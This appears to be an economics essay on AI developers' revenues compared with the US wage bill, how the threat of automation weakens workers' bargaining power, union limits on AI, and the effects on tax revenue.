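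OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about as much as all the employees in a small rich country such as Greece or New Zealand earn, if those employees receive between 35 and 50 percent of national output. Each country produces roughly $250 billion to $300 billion worth of goods and services a year, which would put its wage bill between about $90 billion and $150 billion. Portugal's economy is somewhat larger, and its wage bill is probably still higher than the two companies' revenue.

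Payments to developers can't explain much of the recent fall in the American labor share. If every dollar the two companies receive came out of American wages, employees' share of national income would be about 0.4 percentage points lower. It fell by 1.3 points between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. AI could have caused more of the fall than these payments account for if employers kept most of the savings, as in the bookkeeping example.

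### Where a dollar of revenue goes

The second quarter of 2026 was the most profitable that Anthropic has reported. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had $11.6 billion of revenue that quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Out of every $100 from customers, about $48 went to compute suppliers and $8 was operating profit for the owners. The other $43 or so paid for everything else, including the cloud companies' commission. If that commission is the 6 to 10 percent of revenue that net accounting would remove, at most $37 was left for staff, marketing and offices. On that assumption, compute suppliers and cloud companies together received more than half of Anthropic's revenue.

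Much of the compute money goes to chip makers, since Tully reports that chips and other equipment account for about 80 percent of a data center's cost. The developer's staff may also receive more than its owners. If staff received $25 of the $37 and the rest went to other firms, workers would get about 75 percent of Anthropic's value added, the same as at the bookkeeping firm before it bought AI. But Anthropic had only 5,300 employees at the end of September.

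Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks down spending in the first half of the year by purpose instead. For every $100 of revenue, serving paying customers cost about $14.60, research and development $60, sales and marketing $23, and administration $6, which left an operating loss of about $4. Customers paid almost seven times what it cost to serve them. Some analysts think the $14.60 is too low because it leaves out the compute for free users and the cloud companies' commission, and they estimate that serving customers costs closer to $40.

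Either way, Anthropic charges much more than its models cost to run, as the leader did in the $100 task. It spends most of the difference on building the next model, because otherwise its rivals would catch up. Much of the money that a monopolist would keep as profit therefore goes to the suppliers who sell Anthropic compute for that research.

Profits also depend on how scarce compute is. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion and it had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Part of the reason was a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The bigger cause was about $5 billion of compute bought at short notice, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports. Anthropic says this costs significantly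 more than compute under its long contracts. (Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half comes mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and says little about the business.)

OpenAI is much further from making a profit. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, which exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from its operations, spending about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. Forlini cites a projection that it will use up $45 billion of cash this year. Investors pay for much of OpenAI's work, so at today's prices customers receive some of the gains from AI at investors' expense.

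Both companies have promised to spend far more. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030. OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Tully counts $630 billion in seven of Anthropic's contracts, and the company can't cancel 70 percent of that amount.

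About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments fell due in the twelve months after the end of September, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). To keep compute at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need at least $145 billion of revenue in those months, compared with an $81 billion run rate in October. Its commitments up to 2030 average about $108 billion a year, which would support about $225 billion of annual revenue at the same ratio. That revenue would equal 1.4 percent of the American wage bill, although Anthropic will probably buy more compute than it has already ordered.

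### Tripling every year

The worry about developers' income is about the future, and the growth of the last three years makes an alarming projection easy. The American wage bill is about 150 times the two developers' revenue of $105 billion. If that revenue tripled every year from August 2026, it would reach the wage bill after about four and a half years, early in 2031. A similar calculation by You and Bye for the whole world economy gives about six years.

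The table starts from $105 billion and compares four growth paths. The last follows the pattern that You and Bye expect of a maturing industry, in which annual growth slows from tripling to doubling, then to 50 percent, and then to between 20 and 30 percent.

| Growth from August 2026 | Revenue in August 2030 | Years to reach the American wage bill | Years if the wage bill grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
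| Triples every year | $8.5 trillion | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Doubles every year | $1.7 trillion | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Grows 50% every year | $0.5 trillion | 12.4 | 13.7 |
| Triples, doubles, grows 50%, then 25% a year | $1.2 trillion | 15.6 | 18.9 |

When AI developers' revenue triples, growth in the wage bill hardly affects the gap between the two, but the growth rate of revenue affects it greatly. If the industry matures in the usual way, its revenue in 2030 would still be only about 7 percent of today's American wage bill.

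You and Bye call their own projection very naive and say it isn't a reasonable forecast. Growth usually slows as companies approach the size of the world's largest firms, because they have already made the easiest improvements and sold to most of the likely customers. The surge of 2026 may also have been a one-off. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own, became good enough for everyday work late in 2025. Similarly, after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024. Another surge might follow if AI learned to carry out large projects or to do white-collar work in general, but nobody knows how many such thresholds remain.

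The supply of compute is another obstacle. At 48 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, matching the American wage bill would require about $7.6 trillion of compute a year, almost a quarter of American output. Anthropic has cut this ratio quickly, from $2.51 in early 2025, so the requirement could be much lower. But a developer whose costs fall may also have to cut its prices, and it would then need to sell more work to reach the same revenue.

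In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects, so revenue might lag behind the technology. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does tasks whose results are easy to check and how well it does open-ended ones. Software is fairly easy to check, since a program either passes its tests or fails. If they are right, the revenue growth from coding agents in 2026 is a poor guide to how soon companies will pay for AI to negotiate contracts or manage staff.

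You and Bye's view is partly compatible with this, but it suggests that slow organizations only delay the revenue. They distinguish growth due to better models from growth due to wider use of existing models. If models stopped improving, revenue would still grow for a while as more firms adopted them. They expect that if the two companies pass $300 billion in the next year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even without further progress.

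### Signs of slowing

To triple in a year, revenue has to grow by about 32 percent every quarter. Anthropic's grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, but its run rate rose only 25 percent in the three months to the end of October, from about $65 billion to $81 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan 2026) reports that the company warned investors of a possible sharp slowdown. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, but its run rate then stayed flat for two months and finished November about 20 percent below the company's target.

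Some of this may be customers switching developers. Forlini links OpenAI's trouble partly to the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model, while Google's Neon model has been gaining market share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter mainly to models that had lost ground to rivals, mentions a possible seasonal dip, and expects growth to recover. One developer's bad quarter is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it does suggest that customers can leave more easily than they could if a few developers had locked them in.

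Prices are falling too. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47. The effect so far is modest compared with the price collapse in the $100 task.

Anthropic also depends on a small number of buyers. Its five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average. Just over 11,900 customers pay it at least $100,000 a year, including roughly 1,900 that pay at least $1 million and some 250 that pay at least $10 million. Parekh quotes the investor Ram Ahluwalia, who thinks the consulting firm McKinsey probably has more million-dollar clients than Anthropic.

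Customers that large can bargain for discounts or threaten to leave. Bernstein and Cummings mention that AT&T and other big firms are moving more of their work to open-source models. Leaving is also fairly quick, because a firm can cut most of its spending by using fewer tokens. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from token use and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

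Another 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023. These companies supply Anthropic's compute, sell its models and offer competing ones. If a large part of the wage bill ends up going to AI, they are in a good position to demand a larger share of that money.

### A thirty-trillion-dollar market

Anthropic has described its potential market in terms close to the wage-bill projection. In August, before the filing, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it captured every possible sale, was worth more than $30 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). Anthropic reportedly based the figure on all the work that AI models could do, rather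 than on what companies now spend on software. Parekh reports that in the filing, Anthropic valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025.

Thirty trillion dollars is nearly twice the American wage bill and about a quarter of world output. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the claim absurd because the whole American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. That comparison isn't quite fair, since the market is worldwide, but other doubts are stronger. The investor Alex Brunicki told Nolan that cheaper models built on open-source systems for particular industries could make it hard for Anthropic to capture much of the market. He also said that professional investors will treat the number as a mission statement. In 2019 Uber claimed a $6 trillion market by counting every journey by car and public transport.

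The main problem with the figure is that it values AI's work at what people now earn for it. In the example of the $100 task, competition brought the price down to $8. At the same 8 percent, doing all $30 trillion of work would bring in $2.4 trillion, shared among all developers and their suppliers. Anthropic's reported target is lower still, at close to $200 billion of annual sales by the end of the decade. Reaching it from the October run rate would take growth of only about 25 percent a year, and if sales tripled each year, Anthropic would get there in ten months.

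The companies that build data centers need much more than that. Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the biggest cloud companies must earn $13 trillion to $18 trillion over ten years to justify their investment in AI. They also cite a comparison by Callum Williams of The Economist of several independent estimates, which agree that the industry needs $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030. They put this at five or six times what the companies make now, which implies current revenue of roughly $500 billion. That is almost three times Exponential View's figure of $175 billion, perhaps because it includes what developers pay cloud companies. The additional revenue needed is about 14 to 17 times Exponential View's figure.

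The required amount equals 15 to 19 percent of the American wage bill, though customers all over the world would pay it. If AI earned all of it by replacing paid work, and charged $8 for every $100 of wages replaced, it would have to do work that now costs at least $30 trillion. At $50 for every $100, it would have to replace $4.8 trillion to $6 trillion of pay. Investors will therefore get their money back by 2030 only if AI replaces an enormous amount of work, sells for far more than would be expected in a competitive market, or earns most of its revenue from things nobody is paid to do today. Bernstein and Cummings call the sector a bubble, but they doubt the timing more than the eventual outcome, and Cummings expects that someone will eventually make trillions of dollars of profit from AI.

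Stock market investors are betting on much less than a national wage bill. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). By early December its shares had risen 45 percent, making the company worth about $2.2 trillion. If investors pay 25 times yearly profit, they expect about $87 billion of profit a year, or 0.6 percent of American pay. A company that collected the entire American wage bill and kept a tenth of it as profit would be worth about $39 trillion at the same multiple, before allowing for risk and the years of waiting. Still, $2.2 trillion is already a fortune for Anthropic's owners, including the seven founders who hold most of the power over the company, even though it has not yet earned a steady profit.

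## Studies of AI and workers' bargaining power

AI can lower wages without adding to the revenue of developers such as Anthropic or OpenAI. An employer that could replace its staff with software can offer them smaller raises without buying the software, and it keeps the savings.

### How AI can lower pay before anyone buys it

Economists often model a pay negotiation as the division of a surplus. Suppose a bookkeeper's work is worth $75,000 a year to the firm, and the bookkeeper's best other job would pay $45,000. Any wage between those figures leaves both sides better off than if the bookkeeper left. The surplus is the $30,000 difference, and if the two sides bargain equally well, they split it in half and the bookkeeper earns $60,000.

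What each side falls back on if the talks fail is its outside option. If v is the value of the work, o the worker's outside option, f the firm's outside option and b the part of the surplus that goes to the worker, the wage is

w = o + b(v − o − f)

Without AI, f is zero, because the firm earns nothing if the job is unfilled. Suppose a developer offers a system that does the same $75,000 worth of work for $55,000 a year. Then f rises to $20,000, the surplus shrinks to $10,000 and the wage falls to $50,000. The firm doesn't install the system, because the bookkeeper is now cheaper. The firm saves $10,000 a year, and the developer earns nothing.

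The table shows some variations, in thousands of dollars a year, with the surplus always split in half.

| Case | Value of the work | Worker's outside option | Firm's outside option | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75 | 45 | 0 | 60 |
| AI available for 55 | 75 | 45 | 20 | 50 |
| AI available for 55, and other employers pay less because they have it too | 75 | 40 | 20 | 47.5 |
| AI available for 40 | 75 | 45 | 35 | No deal: the firm installs the AI |
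| No AI, but clients pay less for bookkeeping | 65 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

When AI can do the whole job, the wage no longer depends on the value of the work. It lies halfway between what the worker could earn in another job and the cost of the AI. Competition among developers keeps them from collecting the wages their systems replace, but it also strengthens every employer's threat to replace workers by making it cheaper to carry out.

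In the last row, the wage falls instead because the work has become less valuable. To tell whether workers have lost bargaining power or demand for their work has weakened, researchers have to look at pay and hiring together. Employers that have gained bargaining power pay less and want at least as many people as before, while those whose demand has weakened want fewer people, whatever happens to pay.

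### Evidence on the threat of automation

*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu 2023) models the threat of automation in the American job market. In the model, a firm with an unfilled job learns each quarter what it would cost to automate the job, and looks for a worker only if the cost is too high. The chance to automate later makes an empty job worth more to the firm, so the firm can hold out for a lower wage. Automation becomes more attractive in booms, when workers could otherwise ask for raises.

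They fitted the model to American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. When they held the threat constant, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment fluctuated 36 percent less relative to wages. This result concerns the business cycle and gives little indication of how much the threat lowers wages on average.

Leduc and Liu's comparison of industries is closer to a direct test. As computers got cheaper, industries whose work was easier to automate had lower real wages, more vacancies and lower unemployment than others. Weaker demand for workers would have reduced vacancies, so the combination suggests that wages were lower because workers had less bargaining power. The wage result is shaky, though. It rests on 12 broad industries and is only marginally significant, and when they controlled for union membership, the estimate tripled but became less precise.

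Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used American survey data and an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work, and found that the threat of automation lowers wages, especially where unions are stronger. The formula predicts both effects. A bookkeeper who gets a quarter of the surplus starts at $52,500 and loses $5,000 when the AI arrives, compared with a loss of $10,000 for one who gets half.

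Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found that exposure to industrial robots in Germany raised employers' power over routine workers in parts of the East where unions were weaker. Both results could hold if members of strong unions have more pay to lose but also better ways to defend it.

#### When the wage can't fall

A national union contract or a licensing rule may fix the bookkeeper's wage at $60,000. The firm then buys the $55,000 system, and the bookkeeper moves to the job that pays $45,000. If the system's price reflects its cost, the country has spent $55,000 to free a worker who produces $45,000 of output elsewhere. The firm gains $5,000, the worker loses $15,000, and the country is $10,000 poorer.

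Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that this happened on a large scale. In their model, some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, and the premium doesn't adjust. Firms have the most to gain from automating those jobs, because a machine saves them the premium as well as the ordinary wage.

One study divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. For each group, it estimated the fraction of tasks that machines and software took over between 1980 and 2016. Groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks saw their average wage fall by about 20 percent relative to other groups, after allowing for education, sex and shifts between industries.

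For the same 10 points, wages within a group fell by about 16 percent among the lower-paid members and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles, where the jobs with premiums were. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the lost jobs had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere. They attribute 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups to automation, with lost premiums accounting for a fifth of that contribution. They also calculate that losing these jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains.

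The calculation assumes that machines took over only routine tasks, which is reasonable for robots and office software but not for generative AI. The premiums now at risk could belong to workers whom earlier machines hardly affected.

#### Was it machines or weaker unions?

Stansbury and Summers, in *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, put more weight on unions, law and management. They added up the extra pay that Americans earned for belonging to a union or working at a large firm or in a well-paid industry. This extra pay fell from 12 percent of nonfinancial corporations' net value added in the early 1980s to 6 percent in the 2010s, enough to explain the whole fall in the labor share at these companies. Across industries, the loss of extra pay predicted the fall in the labor share better than rising concentration did.

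They doubt that technology was the main cause. Union membership in private firms fell from over a third of workers in the 1950s to 6 percent, and from the mid-1980s it shrank at nearly the same rate in sectors with very different exposure to technology and trade. It also fell faster in the United States than in most other rich countries, which had the same technology. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue instead that technology, trade and concentration all reduce labor's share mainly through bargaining power, by making it more costly to lose a job.

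In *Stansbury and Summers on the declining bargaining power of labor* (Marginal Revolution, 2020), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that more desperate workers should have accepted jobs faster, but hiring after 2009 was unusually slow. Replying to such questions, Stansbury and Summers accept that closer monitoring of employees could have pushed pay down. AI makes monitoring cheaper, so it could weaken workers even in jobs it can't do.

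If Stansbury and Summers are right, by the time generative AI appeared American workers had already lost about half of the extra pay they got from bargaining power, so they have less of it to lose than in 1980. They also have fewer unions to defend it.

### Hiring and pay since 2022

The best evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees at the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted their occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI. They found no widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other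 three groups. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer beginners; they did not lay off more of them. Base pay moved similarly in exposed and less exposed jobs, and young recruits' starting pay had no clear connection with exposure. In terms of the bargaining example, demand for beginners weakened while their wage stayed the same. However, pay may be slow to adjust, and ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares.

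Whether AI caused the gap is uncertain. In the firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could follow back to 2018, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points behind those in the least exposed fifth. The difference halves when the researchers control for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees. That could be because graduates have other problems, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, or because AI replaces the textbook knowledge they bring. In a national census survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points, compared with 13 at the ADP firms.

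Two patterns point to AI as a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it more as a helper.

Other countries give a mixed picture:

- **Norway.** Workers there used generative AI more than anywhere else in Europe in 2025. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026), researchers who tried three methods found no evidence that young people are especially vulnerable.
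- **Sweden.** Researchers at Örebro University blame a weak economy for most of the fall in job advertisements, but think generative AI explains part of a drop in young people's employment.
- **France.** The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no visible fall in total headcount. The French Treasury warns that some firms use AI as a cover for layoffs they had other reasons to make.
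- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found little sign in November 2026 that AI had cut hiring substantially. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) points out that young people's prospects began to worsen before large language models existed.

These studies mostly measure employment, but *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a study of wages by economists at the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure to AI with records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. In the 11 most exposed occupations, real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points slower than in occupations with little exposure, and employment didn't change significantly. The loss was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and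 there was no measurable loss for the best-paid quarter.

Apollo found slower raises with steady employment, which is what a threat of replacement would produce. This is the closest the 2026 evidence comes to showing weaker bargaining power. But the result covers only 11 occupations, and another shock to low-paid service work could have the same effect. A proper test would also need to identify employers that could have bought an AI system but chose not to, which Apollo can't do.

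It estimates that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. That is 0.2 percent of the American wage bill and about a fifth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. A study of 138 million workers by IESE Business School, which Lichtenberg also describes, instead found that starting pay at exposed firms fell most for junior roles and that those firms also hired fewer juniors relative to mid-level staff. Weaker demand is the simpler explanation when pay and hiring fall together.

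Call centers show how weaker demand for labor can reduce workers' bargaining power. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. That lower pay is now the outside option for those who still work in call centers. In the United States, older customer service representatives have largely kept their jobs, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

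Employers seem to expect to keep much of what AI saves them. Genre and Parpais analyzed an early 2026 Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms. The firms expect AI to raise productivity and cut employment moderately over three years, but they don't expect their selling prices to fall significantly.

### Union contracts that limit AI

A union can protect wages by limiting the employer's option to use AI in place of its members. American screenwriters won such limits in 2023, in the contract that ended their 148-day strike. Studios may not treat AI-generated text as source material. Writers usually earn less for adapting existing material than for writing an original script, so without this rule a studio could generate a poor first draft and pay a writer the lower rate to fix it. Studios also have to tell writers when material they hand over came from AI, and they can't force writers to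 use AI. The two sides didn't settle whether studios may train AI on old scripts, and the Writers Guild reserved the right to challenge such training.

The contract binds only the companies that signed it. If audiences turn to AI-made videos from other companies, demand for screenwriters falls regardless of the contract's terms.

Video game performers won a further protection in 2025, after a strike of more than ten months. Their agreement lets them suspend their consent for companies to generate new material from digital copies of them during a strike. Without this right, a company could keep working with the strikers' voices, and the strike would cost it much less.

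Dockworkers have long bargained over automation. The 2018 contract for ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts banned fully automated terminals and equipment, and allowed partly automated equipment only after the two sides agreed on staffing. In 2024 the union demanded a ban on partly automated equipment too. A three-day strike won a pay rise of about 62 percent over six years, but the contract that members ratified in 2025 still banned only full automation. Employers may introduce partly automated equipment if they guarantee jobs alongside it.

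The West Coast dockworkers' union instead agreed in 1960 to let employers bring in machines in return for $29 million over five and a half years, mainly for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. In 2008 the union accepted employers' right to automate terminals, and several terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated.

Few workers can copy the dockworkers, who can halt a large part of a country's trade in a day. The agreements also mainly protect people who already have the job. An employer that promises not to replace its staff with technology can still leave posts empty when people retire, so there are fewer jobs for those who would have joined later.

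### Bargaining over information

AI developers need text, images and records that other people produce and could withhold. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that these producers bargain over this material collectively. Bargaining is difficult because copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price toward zero. Copyright and the effort of extracting insights used to give producers some protection, but AI weakens that protection.

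Under the bargaining formula, workers can get more by negotiating as a group. Suppose 10,000 journalists have written articles that are together worth $50 million to a developer. Because the articles overlap, losing any one journalist's work would cost the developer only $10. Journalists who negotiate alone get half of that, or $5 each. If they sell only as a group, they get half of the $50 million, or $2,500 each.

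Vincent and colleagues want trusted organizations to represent groups of people whose information AI developers use. Journalists, researchers and artists could form such groups, and so could ordinary users, whose conversations with chatbots are also useful to developers. The organizations would negotiate payment, what developers may use the information for and what they must disclose. Because sellers who agree on a price can break competition law, governments would have to create an exemption, or "safe harbor". Researchers would also have to get better at measuring how much a given set of data improves a model.

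Vincent and colleagues find two alternatives insufficient. They think regulation alone would run into the developers' political influence and be hard to coordinate between countries. Open models might spread power, but the best closed models could stay ahead, and profiting from an open model takes capital.

The proposal has weaknesses. Developers have already trained on much of what exists, so a group can withhold mainly what it produces from now on. If courts let developers train on published work without permission, they can use it for free without reaching a deal. Developers' growing reliance on reinforcement learning also makes articles and user records less important to them. And if every developer had to pay for licenses, the richest could afford them most easily, which might leave fewer developers. Bargaining seems most promising for new information that isn't public, such as fresh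 reporting, laboratory data or a hospital's records.

### Who could gain leverage

While clerks and call center workers lose bargaining power, other groups could gain some, most obviously the AI developers' own employees. Anthropic's run-rate revenue is about $15 million per employee, so a few departures can be expensive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within days.

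Employees have sometimes used this power for public ends. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. When others protested in 2024 over a cloud contract with Israel, Google dismissed about 50 people. Employees who own shares gain when the company does, so they are an unreliable check on it. Their leverage will shrink if AI takes over more of the work of building AI, as it has already taken over much of the programming.

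Electricians and other tradespeople who build data centers have a different advantage, because delays cost their customers far more than wages do. A $10 billion data center might contain $8 billion of chips and other equipment. If the equipment lasts four years, each idle day wastes about $5.5 million. Doubling the pay of 500 electricians who earn $100,000 a year would cost about $140,000 a day. The advantage ends when construction does, because a finished data center needs few people to run it. Nearby residents can also cause delays. Lichtenberg cites a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026.

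Licensing laws help doctors, lawyers and pharmacists bargain, because an employer can't threaten to give AI a task that only a licensed person may do, such as signing a prescription. Rules can also slow the adoption of AI in jobs that don't require a license. In a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers, 16.8 percent of medical secretaries used AI, compared with a predicted 61 percent, because privacy rules and the consequences of errors made them cautious.

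But a licensing rule that requires a professional's signature does not protect the hours of work behind it. If AI lets one lawyer check and sign what five used to write, that lawyer can charge more, and employers need fewer of the others. Acemoglu and Restrepo also count licensing among the reasons some jobs pay a premium, and in their model that premium gives employers a reason to automate whatever part of the job the law allows.

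## What governments lose when wages shrink: the tax arithmetic

When employers pay people less, governments collect less, because most income tax and social security contributions come out of people's pay. Governments tax profits too, but companies have more ways to reduce or postpone their taxes than employees do. If AI moves income from workers to AI developers, the loss of tax revenue depends on who receives it and in which country.

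### Where the revenue comes from

The table shows the sources of tax revenue in 2023 for the United States and the average member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. It covers all levels of government and uses data from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025).

| Source of revenue | United States | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 40.0% | 23.7% |
| Social security contributions | 23.5% | 25.5% |
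| Corporate income tax | 8.6% | 11.9% |
| Value-added tax (VAT) | 0% | 20.5% |
| Other taxes on goods and services | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| Property taxes | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Other | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Total tax as a share of GDP | 25.6% | 33.7% |

People pay personal income tax on dividends and pensions as well as wages. The OECD (2025) broke down this tax by source for 29 countries, and pay from employment was the largest source in all of them. It supplied 60 to 80 percent of the tax in 15 countries. Income from capital supplied less than 5 percent in ten countries.

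If the United States is in that range of 60 to 80 percent, employees' pay provides roughly half of its tax revenue, compared with 40 to 45 percent in the average OECD country. American governments would then collect about 25 cents on each dollar of pay, and they would lose almost $80 billion a year if the labor share fell by one percentage point, before counting the tax they collect from whoever receives the money instead.

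Many countries' tax revenue is coming to depend more on wages. In 2024 the average OECD country collected a record 34.1 percent of GDP in tax. Social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 countries with data, and income tax rose in 28.

### One hundred dollars that used to be wages

Suppose the bookkeeping firm stops paying $100 to a bookkeeper and pays it to an AI developer. The firm used to deduct the wage from its taxable profit and now deducts the fee, so its tax bill stays the same. Tax revenue changes only by the difference between the tax the bookkeeper used to pay and the tax the developer pays now.

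An unmarried American whose job costs the employer $60,000 a year and comes with no benefits earns a salary of about $55,700. Employer and employee each pay 7.65 percent of the salary in payroll taxes, and the employee pays about $4,500 in federal income tax. These taxes total $21.70 for every $100 the job costs.

The federal tax on corporate profit is 21 percent. If the developer paid it on the whole $100, the government would collect $21 and lose only 70 cents. But American law allows two large deductions. Since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of servers and of research done in the United States in the year they spend the money, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. They can also use past losses to cancel up to 80 percent of a year's taxable profit. The table shows the tax on $100 of profit before these deductions.

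| Developer's situation | Taxable profit | Federal corporate tax |
|---|---|---|
| No deductions | $100 | $21.00 |
| Spends $60 on servers | $40 | $8.40 |
| Has large past losses | $20 | $4.20 |
| Both | $8 | $1.68 |

The government collects some of the missing tax later or from other taxpayers. A developer that deducts the cost of a server this year can't deduct it again next year, although a growing company can keep postponing the tax by buying more servers each year. The $60 also becomes income for chip makers and builders. If $35 of it were profit for American suppliers with no deductions, they would pay about $7 in tax on it.

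Shareholders owe tax as well. If the developer paid the full $21, with no deductions, and distributed the other $79 as dividends to rich American shareholders, they would pay up to 23.8 percent of it, or another $18.80. The government would collect almost twice what it got from the bookkeeper. But fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends. Shareholders owe nothing on a rising share price until they sell, and their heirs can avoid tax on the gain altogether. Pension funds and foreign investors often pay little or nothing.

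The bookkeeper will probably find other work, too. Someone who moves to a job that costs the new employer $45,000 still pays about 70 percent as much federal tax as before. If the former employer keeps part of the saving as profit, the government taxes that profit. The government collects least when the saving reaches households as lower prices, because a family that pays less for its tax return owes no federal tax on the difference.

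US corporate profits reached a record share of national income in 2026, yet federal corporate tax receipts in the first eight months of the fiscal year were 30 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). After nine months they were down $86 billion, or 24 percent, while income and payroll tax receipts had risen, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The larger deductions of 2025 are a likely reason for the drop. On these figures, corporate tax made up less than 7 percent of federal receipts.

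### The most that a tax on wages can raise

Governments could respond to a falling labor share by taxing wages more heavily. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate how far that could go. Both are economists at the University of Virginia, and Korinek also worked on the models of automation and of competition among developers.

Let a be capital's share of output, so labor's share is 1 − a. Let t be the tax rate on wages, and g the responsiveness of work to pay. With g = 0.5, people work about 5 percent less when the part of their pay that they keep falls by 10 percent. If the stock of machines doesn't change, output is proportional to hours worked raised to the power 1 − a, and hours are proportional to (1 − t)^g. Revenue is t times labor's share of output, so it is proportional to t(1 − t)^(g(1−a)). This is highest when t = 1/(1 + g(1 − a)). Multiplying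 that rate by labor's share gives the most that the tax can raise as a share of output:

(1 − a) / (1 + g(1 − a))

| Capital's share of output (a) | Labor's share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 95% | 10% |

The table uses g = 0.5. Raising g lowers the maximum much more when labor's share is large. With g = 1, the maximum drops from 46 to 38 percent in the top row, but only from 9.5 to 9.1 percent in the bottom row.

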